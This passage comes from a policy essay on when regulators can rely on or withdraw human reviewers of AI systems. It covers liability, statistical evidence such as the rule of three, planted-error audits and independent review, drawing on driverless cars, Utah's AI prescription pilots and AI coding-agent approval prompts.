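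- Both companies would have to monitor the system after release, and those using it would report serious failures and near-misses to a central database.

This would have helped in the Uber case, because a court could have asked about the missing second operator and the unwatched recordings instead of looking only at the phone. It would also help victims who can't examine how an AI system works. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, takes a similar approach when technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove.

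Under Htin's proposal, a company could follow every process and still have a supervisor who catches almost nothing. Htin suggests, for example, that systems should show which data influenced a decision, but experiments have found little benefit from explanations. The proposal would also give companies a safe harbour by treating compliance with a recognised standard as initial evidence of reasonable care. If the standard doesn't require anyone to measure the catch rate, this could protect companies from lawsuits even when their oversight is nominal. A better safe harbour would also require the company to test its supervisors with known errors and act on the results.

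### Would strict liability make the supervisor unnecessary?

Under strict liability, the company pays for harm its system causes even if nobody was negligent, so the victim doesn't need a supervisor to blame. The company can still employ a supervisor, but would do so to prevent losses.

Suppose an AI makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 1,000 wrong. Human reviewers catch 30% of the errors, at a cost of $500,000. If the company must pay $500 in compensation for each uncaught error, the reviewers save it $150,000, so it would do better to dismiss them and compensate everyone. If it must pay $5,000, they save it $1.5 million and are worth keeping. The company would also have a reason to measure the real catch rate, since it would pay for every error the reviewers missed.

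Htin prefers negligence because strict liability could discourage innovation and open-source development, and because AI systems change after release. The concern about discouraging development would be reasonable if developers had to pay for every misuse of their products. But a law could limit strict liability to companies that operate a system commercially, and to harm that the system itself caused. Changes after release seem to be a reason to hold the operating company liable, since it usually makes or accepts them.

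Strict liability has other limits. A small company might go bankrupt after one serious accident, so it would need compulsory insurance. Victims would still have to show that the system caused their loss, which is much harder for someone an algorithm turned down for a job than for someone hit by a car. A rejected applicant may not know there was an error, and may not be able to prove that they would otherwise have got the job. That applicant would still benefit from a reviewer with the authority to reopen the application, whoever pays for the mistake.

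## What evidence should allow the person to be withdrawn, and what else could a regulator ask for?

A regulator deciding whether to lift a human presence requirement needs to know how many errors the human reviewers miss. A company that had to pay for each of those errors would want to know this too before it dismissed the reviewers. Most criteria for lifting the requirement instead count patients, prescriptions or miles, and the counts are usually too small to rule out a fairly high failure rate.

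### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

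p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a regulator that sees n independent cases without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

An AI that makes no errors in 100 cases could therefore still have a failure rate of 3%. With no errors, the rate could still be 1.2% after the 250 patients in Doctronic's original first phase, and 0.24% after all 1,250 patients in its first two phases. An AI that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year could complete the first phase without an error and still get more than 1,000 of them wrong.

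Even these figures are optimistic, because real cases often aren't independent. If 200 of the 250 patients take the same blood pressure drug, the run is good evidence about that drug but poor evidence about blood thinners.

The rule also shows how little California's test miles can prove. A company that drives 50,000 miles without a crash has shown only that its cars crash less than once every 16,700 miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gives the rate for American drivers as 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles. A car could therefore crash about 30 times as often as a human driver and still complete the phase without a crash.

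Deaths are much rarer, at 1.09 per 100 million miles. A company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles would fall just short, even if nobody had died in a crash with one of its cars.

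If there are some deaths, the company needs a more precise estimate, which takes many more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. A safer car would need even longer, because it would take more miles to reach 96 deaths.

California doesn't rely on miles alone, and 50,000 miles should be enough to expose a car that makes a serious mistake every few thousand miles. That distance is a sensible minimum for starting the next phase, as long as nobody treats it as proof that the car is as safe as a human driver.

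### What a pass mark allows

A pass mark is better than a count of cases, but it has the same problem. Legion's AI needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests, which allows four disagreements. With four disagreements in 250, the 95% upper bound on the true disagreement rate is about 3.6%.

| True rate of disagreement | Chance of passing with 250 requests |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89% |
| 2% | 44% |
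| 3% | 13% |

If Utah wanted to be 95% confident that the true disagreement rate was below 2%, it could allow only one disagreement in 250 requests. But an AI with a true rate of 1% would then fail about 70% of the time. With 1,000 requests, the state could allow 12 disagreements with the same confidence, and that AI would pass about 79% of the time. A larger sample therefore makes the test fairer to the company and safer for patients. Legion's second stage, which allows nine disagreements in 1,000, is a much stronger test than its first, and passing it would put the 95% upper bound on the true rate at about 1.6% or lower.

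A less obvious weakness of Nolla's rule that its AI must miss no hard stops is that few patients may test it. If 300 patients ask for acne treatment and 20 of them are pregnant, under 18 or otherwise ineligible, only those 20 test the rule. Even if the AI caught all 20, its true miss rate could be as high as about 14%. The state could fix this cheaply by adding a few hundred simulated patients with hard stops.

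### Why a supervised trial can mislead

Doctronic has reported no adverse events. It received 2,317 refill requests from January to September 2026, and its AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), which cites an investigation that the radio station KUER published. By the rule of three, 600 renewals without an adverse event would still be consistent with a rate as high as 0.5%, or one in 200.

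That rate would apply to the AI and its reviewers together. Physicians were still checking every renewal in July, so their interventions may have prevented harm to some patients. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns.

The reviewers' catch rate changes what a clean record can prove. If the AI errs in a share e of cases and reviewers catch a share c of its errors, the chance that they detect an error in any one case is e × c. After n cases in which they detect nothing, the upper bound on the AI's own error rate is therefore

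e ≈ 3/(n × c)

| Cases with no error detected | Reviewers catch every error | They catch 50% | They catch 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 4% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.48% | 0.8% |

A regulator that doesn't know c can't tell which column applies. The agreement rate won't help, because reviewers who defer to the AI miss its errors, which makes its record look better.

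There is a partial solution for self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock point out that after a safety driver takes over, the developer can analyse what the car would have done without the takeover and whether it would have crashed. This separates the car's performance from the driver's, but only when the driver took over.

Updates may also change the system during the trial, so the version that passes may differ from the one that started. Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy includes "feedback loops" that use clinical outcomes to train the AI, and regular updates to its safety settings. At fewer than 67 completed renewals a month, the data on a version used for one month could at best show that its error rate was below about 4.5%.

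Restarting the trial after every small change would be wasteful. The company could instead run each new version on a stored set of past cases with known answers, and restart the trial only if the results differed in ways that mattered. The regulator would have to keep some of those cases secret so that the company couldn't tune the system to them.

### How to tell a real condition from a nominal one

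Crootof and colleagues argue that policymakers should regulate "the human-in-the-loop system" instead of just adding a human, as regulators have done for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. A regulator applying this to a human presence requirement would check whether the person has the means to do the job and how well they do it.

Planted errors are the most direct check. An auditor puts cases with known mistakes among the real ones and counts how many the reviewers catch. To estimate a catch rate c to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

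n = 1.96² × c × (1 − c)/m²

Estimating a catch rate of 50% with a margin of ten percentage points would require 96 planted errors, which would take reviewers about ten hours at six minutes each. A margin of five points would require nearly 400 errors.

Hiding the planted errors is harder. If an auditor put 100 of them among Doctronic's first 250 patients, more than a quarter of the cases would be fake, and the reviewers would soon become suspicious. At one planted error for every 19 real cases, the auditor would need 2,000 reviews in total, or about eight months' work at the rate Doctronic has received requests. The planted errors must include missing information as well as visible mistakes, and the auditor must make sure that no fake prescription reaches a pharmacy.

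Blind independent review shows which real errors get past both the AI and its reviewers. A second clinician decides a random sample of cases without seeing what the AI or the first reviewer decided. This clinician should also have information that the AI lacked. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers in JAMA Internal Medicine who note that public documents don't show that Doctronic's AI can see laboratory results or physicians' notes, and that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A blind reviewer who saw only the AI's interview would lack the same data.

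The overlap between two independent reviewers' findings also gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. If one finds 30 errors, the other finds 20 in the same cases, and 10 are on both lists, the first reviewer caught half of the errors the second found. The first reviewer's 30 errors are then probably about half of the total, which suggests there are 60 errors, 20 of which both reviewers missed. The true total is probably higher, since an error that is hard for one physician to see is often hard for another.

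These checks can use records the company already has, such as the time reviewers spend on each case, how many cases they handle in a shift, and how often and why they override the system. A limit on cases per hour would have stopped Cigna's doctors from signing rejections every 1.2 seconds. But a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else, so time records are better for exposing bad reviews than for proving good ones. Doctronic's contract requires its system to log every decision point, so an auditor should be able to reconstruct what the AI did.

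Reviewers also need the authority to stop the system, and enough independence to use that authority. The company can pay for the reviews without choosing or employing the reviewers, for example through a fee to the regulator, which then pays them.

Finally, the regulator should write down in advance what results would end the reviews and what results would bring them back. According to News From The States, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy could modify or cancel Doctronic's pilot if the pilot missed its safety benchmarks. However, the original contract set no values for those benchmarks. With the company's agreement, the office also changed what data it collected during the pilot. Such a change can be a sensible response to experience, but it also makes it easier for both parties to choose measures that look good.

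A criterion for restoring reviews works only if somebody is likely to notice the problem. Doctronic's final phase requires physicians to check 5 to 10% of renewals each month, which is three to seven prescriptions at the volumes so far. If the AI's error rate rose to 3%, a reviewer who checked seven prescriptions a month and caught every error in them would still find none in about four months out of five. A sample's reliability depends mostly on how many cases it contains, so a minimum number of checks would work better than a percentage while volumes are low.

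### Four conditions compared

In this table, "not shown" means the public rules, contracts and results contain no such check, though a company may run one privately.

| Check | California's driverless permits | Utah's prescribing agreements | US exemption for medical advice software | Claude Code's approval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate from planted errors | Not shown | Not shown | Not required | 13.6% in Anthropic's test |
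| Blind independent review | Not shown | Outside evaluators, but not shown whether they work blind | Not required | Not shown |
| Time per case | Doesn't apply, since the driver watches continuously | Not shown | Not required | Not shown |
| Workload limits | Working hours for remote drivers of heavy trucks, but no limit on vehicles per remote assistant | Not shown | Not required | Not shown |
| Override records | Monthly reports of takeovers after system failures | Monthly agreement rates | Not required | Approval rates that Anthropic chose to publish |
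| Authority to stop the system | Yes | Yes in the first stage; later reviews come after the pharmacy has the prescription | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer not paid by the developer | No | No for Doctronic; not shown for Legion; unclear for Nolla | Usually | Yes |
| Criterion for withdrawing the person | Test miles and an approved safety case | Pass marks for Legion and Nolla; none in Doctronic's original contract | None, since the professional stays | At least as safe as an average user, in Anthropic's judgement |
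| Criterion for restoring the person | DMV can order it, but no fixed trigger shown | Automatic for Nolla after a severe event; not in Doctronic's original contract | Doesn't apply | Three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session |

The only catch rate here comes from Anthropic, which had no regulator to satisfy and used the figure to justify removing most of the prompts. A company whose permit depends on its reviewers has much less reason to run such a test, because it could lose the permit if the result is low. The regulator therefore has to require the test at the start, before anyone knows which side the result will help.

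The exemption also shows that independence isn't enough. Most of the clinicians who use the software don't work for its maker, and they can all ignore its advice, but nobody has to record whether they ever ignore it.

### Green's institutional oversight

Green wants governments to stop treating a human reviewer as the main protection against a bad algorithm. Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to write a report justifying the algorithm. Some uses, including police facial recognition, would be ruled out however accurate the system was. For other uses, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far tests show the algorithm can be trusted.

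An algorithm can do most of the deciding, perhaps with light supervision, if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little judgement. People should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable. In mixed cases, people would also decide alone by default, unless evidence showed that the algorithm improved their decisions. An agency that planned to rely on human oversight would also need evidence that the oversight worked. It would have to publish its evidence in a report and get approval through a public review before using the system.

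After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed poor detective work. The same chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green's process would have required the department to defend that figure before any detective used the system.

Public review would also have brought Utah's medical board into the Doctronic decision before the pilot started. But it takes time and staff, and Utah already has about 40 proposals to assess. The people most likely to take part are those with something to gain or lose, including professions that want to keep the work. Green designed the process for government agencies, so a regulator would have to adapt it for a company's product.

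The most serious objection is that an agency may be unable to get the evidence without using the system. A silent trial can provide some of it. The AI makes a recommendation in each case, but professionals decide as usual without seeing it, so it can't influence them. Researchers can then compare the two. The trial saves no labour while it runs, and it can't show how people would behave once they relied on the AI.

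### Standards, incident reports and caps

A performance standard sets the error rate the system has to beat and lets the company decide whether it needs people to do so. The FDA came close to this with IDx-DR, whose maker discussed accuracy thresholds with the agency before its trial. The approach works well when experts can establish the right answer and errors are common enough to count. Showing that an AI errs in less than 0.5% of cases takes at least 600 cases without an error, which is feasible. The equivalent test for road deaths takes at least 275 million miles. A standard covers only what it measures, so a company held to a standard for wrong prescriptions may neglect the patients its AI turns away.

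Incident reporting is cheaper and covers what happens in real use. California's police notices for traffic violations are especially useful because they don't depend on the company noticing its own mistakes. Police have been able to issue them since July 2026, and Covington reports that the company has 72 hours to respond.

Incident reports work less well for errors that nobody sees, such as an unfair loan refusal. They can also bias the comparison against the AI if human errors go unreported. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes in the United States go unreported. A driverless fleet whose operator reported every scratch could look worse than human drivers even if it was safer.

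Caps on fleets or volumes limit the damage while evidence is still weak, and a regulator can tie them to the rule of three. If n cases have passed without a failure, and the regulator will accept at most H expected failures before its next decision, the cap should be

H × n/3

With H at ten, a company with 250 clean cases could handle 833 more. If those were clean too, the next cap would be about 3,600, and the one after that more than 15,000. The cap would therefore not hold back a good system for long, provided somebody independent checked that the cases were clean. It would mainly hurt people who would have benefited from a larger rollout. A cap also does not protect the individual patient whose prescription is wrong, so it suits errors that are fairly mild or easy to reverse.

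California has another control that doesn't need a person in each vehicle. In an emergency, local officials can send driverless car companies a message marking an area to avoid, and each company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. Officials can therefore order the cars out of an area without finding a remote assistant for each one.

### Safety cases, insurance and audits

California's rules require a company's safety case to cover at least 14 areas. This is a big improvement on the voluntary safety assessments that federal regulators have encouraged for nearly a decade, in which companies mostly described their products in general terms. According to Covington, companies objected that California's version went beyond the industry's own definition of a safety case. The greater risk is that a company will write a persuasive document and the regulator will lack the expertise to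 find what is missing. The DMV can hire outside experts, but smaller agencies may not be able to afford them.

Insurance helps victims only if they can claim. California requires companies to show that they can pay damages, through insurance, their own funds or a bond. Doctronic's malpractice insurance may be hard for patients to use, because the company's terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration, according to Nonalgorithmic. If few patients can claim, the insurer has little reason to care how well the AI works. A regulator that accepts insurance in place of a reviewer should therefore also ban terms like these, as Utah has partly done with Nolla.

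An automated checker could also replace the person. Doctronic's contract already requires a language model to review every patient interaction for quality and safety. In Anthropic's test, a classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did, so an automated checker may be the better safeguard. But no one has published how many errors Doctronic's checker catches. An auditor could measure its catch rate with the same planted errors it used for the physicians, and should include mistakes that the two models might share.

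Outside audits make most of these alternatives more credible, and they needn't be expensive. Utah has ten volunteer clinicians reviewing Doctronic's data, according to Nonalgorithmic. The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals, so at six minutes a case, the clinicians could divide them up and review them all in about six hours each. But volunteers won't work well in the long term, because the work will grow with the number of prescriptions and pilots. If the company pays for audits, the regulator should choose the auditor and receive the results directly, so that the auditor doesn't depend on pleasing the company.

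### When a person is still the better choice

A person is often the better choice for rare, high-stakes decisions. If a bank makes 50 exceptionally large payments a year, even a year without errors would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 6%, so the bank could never gather enough evidence to trust an AI alone. A person could spend an hour reviewing each payment in only 50 hours a year. For a million small payments, it would make more sense to test the system and audit a sample.

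People are also worth keeping if they have information the system lacks, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County did, and enough time to act on it. The same applies when a system moves into new conditions and nobody yet knows how it will fail, because a standard can test only for failures somebody has thought of.

Some decisions can't be tested for correctness. Green thinks algorithms are better suited to pure predictions than to decisions that also require balancing competing goals. A court can measure how well a program predicts reoffending, but it can't use the error rate to decide how much that risk should count against a defendant's need to care for a child.

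The person's time might also be better used. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical board, told the Associated Press that when patients return after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed. A physician who approves a renewal on screen could easily miss such a change. Utah could let the AI handle routine renewals and require patients to see a clinician once or twice a year, when the clinician could examine them, order blood tests and ask whether they still need the drug.
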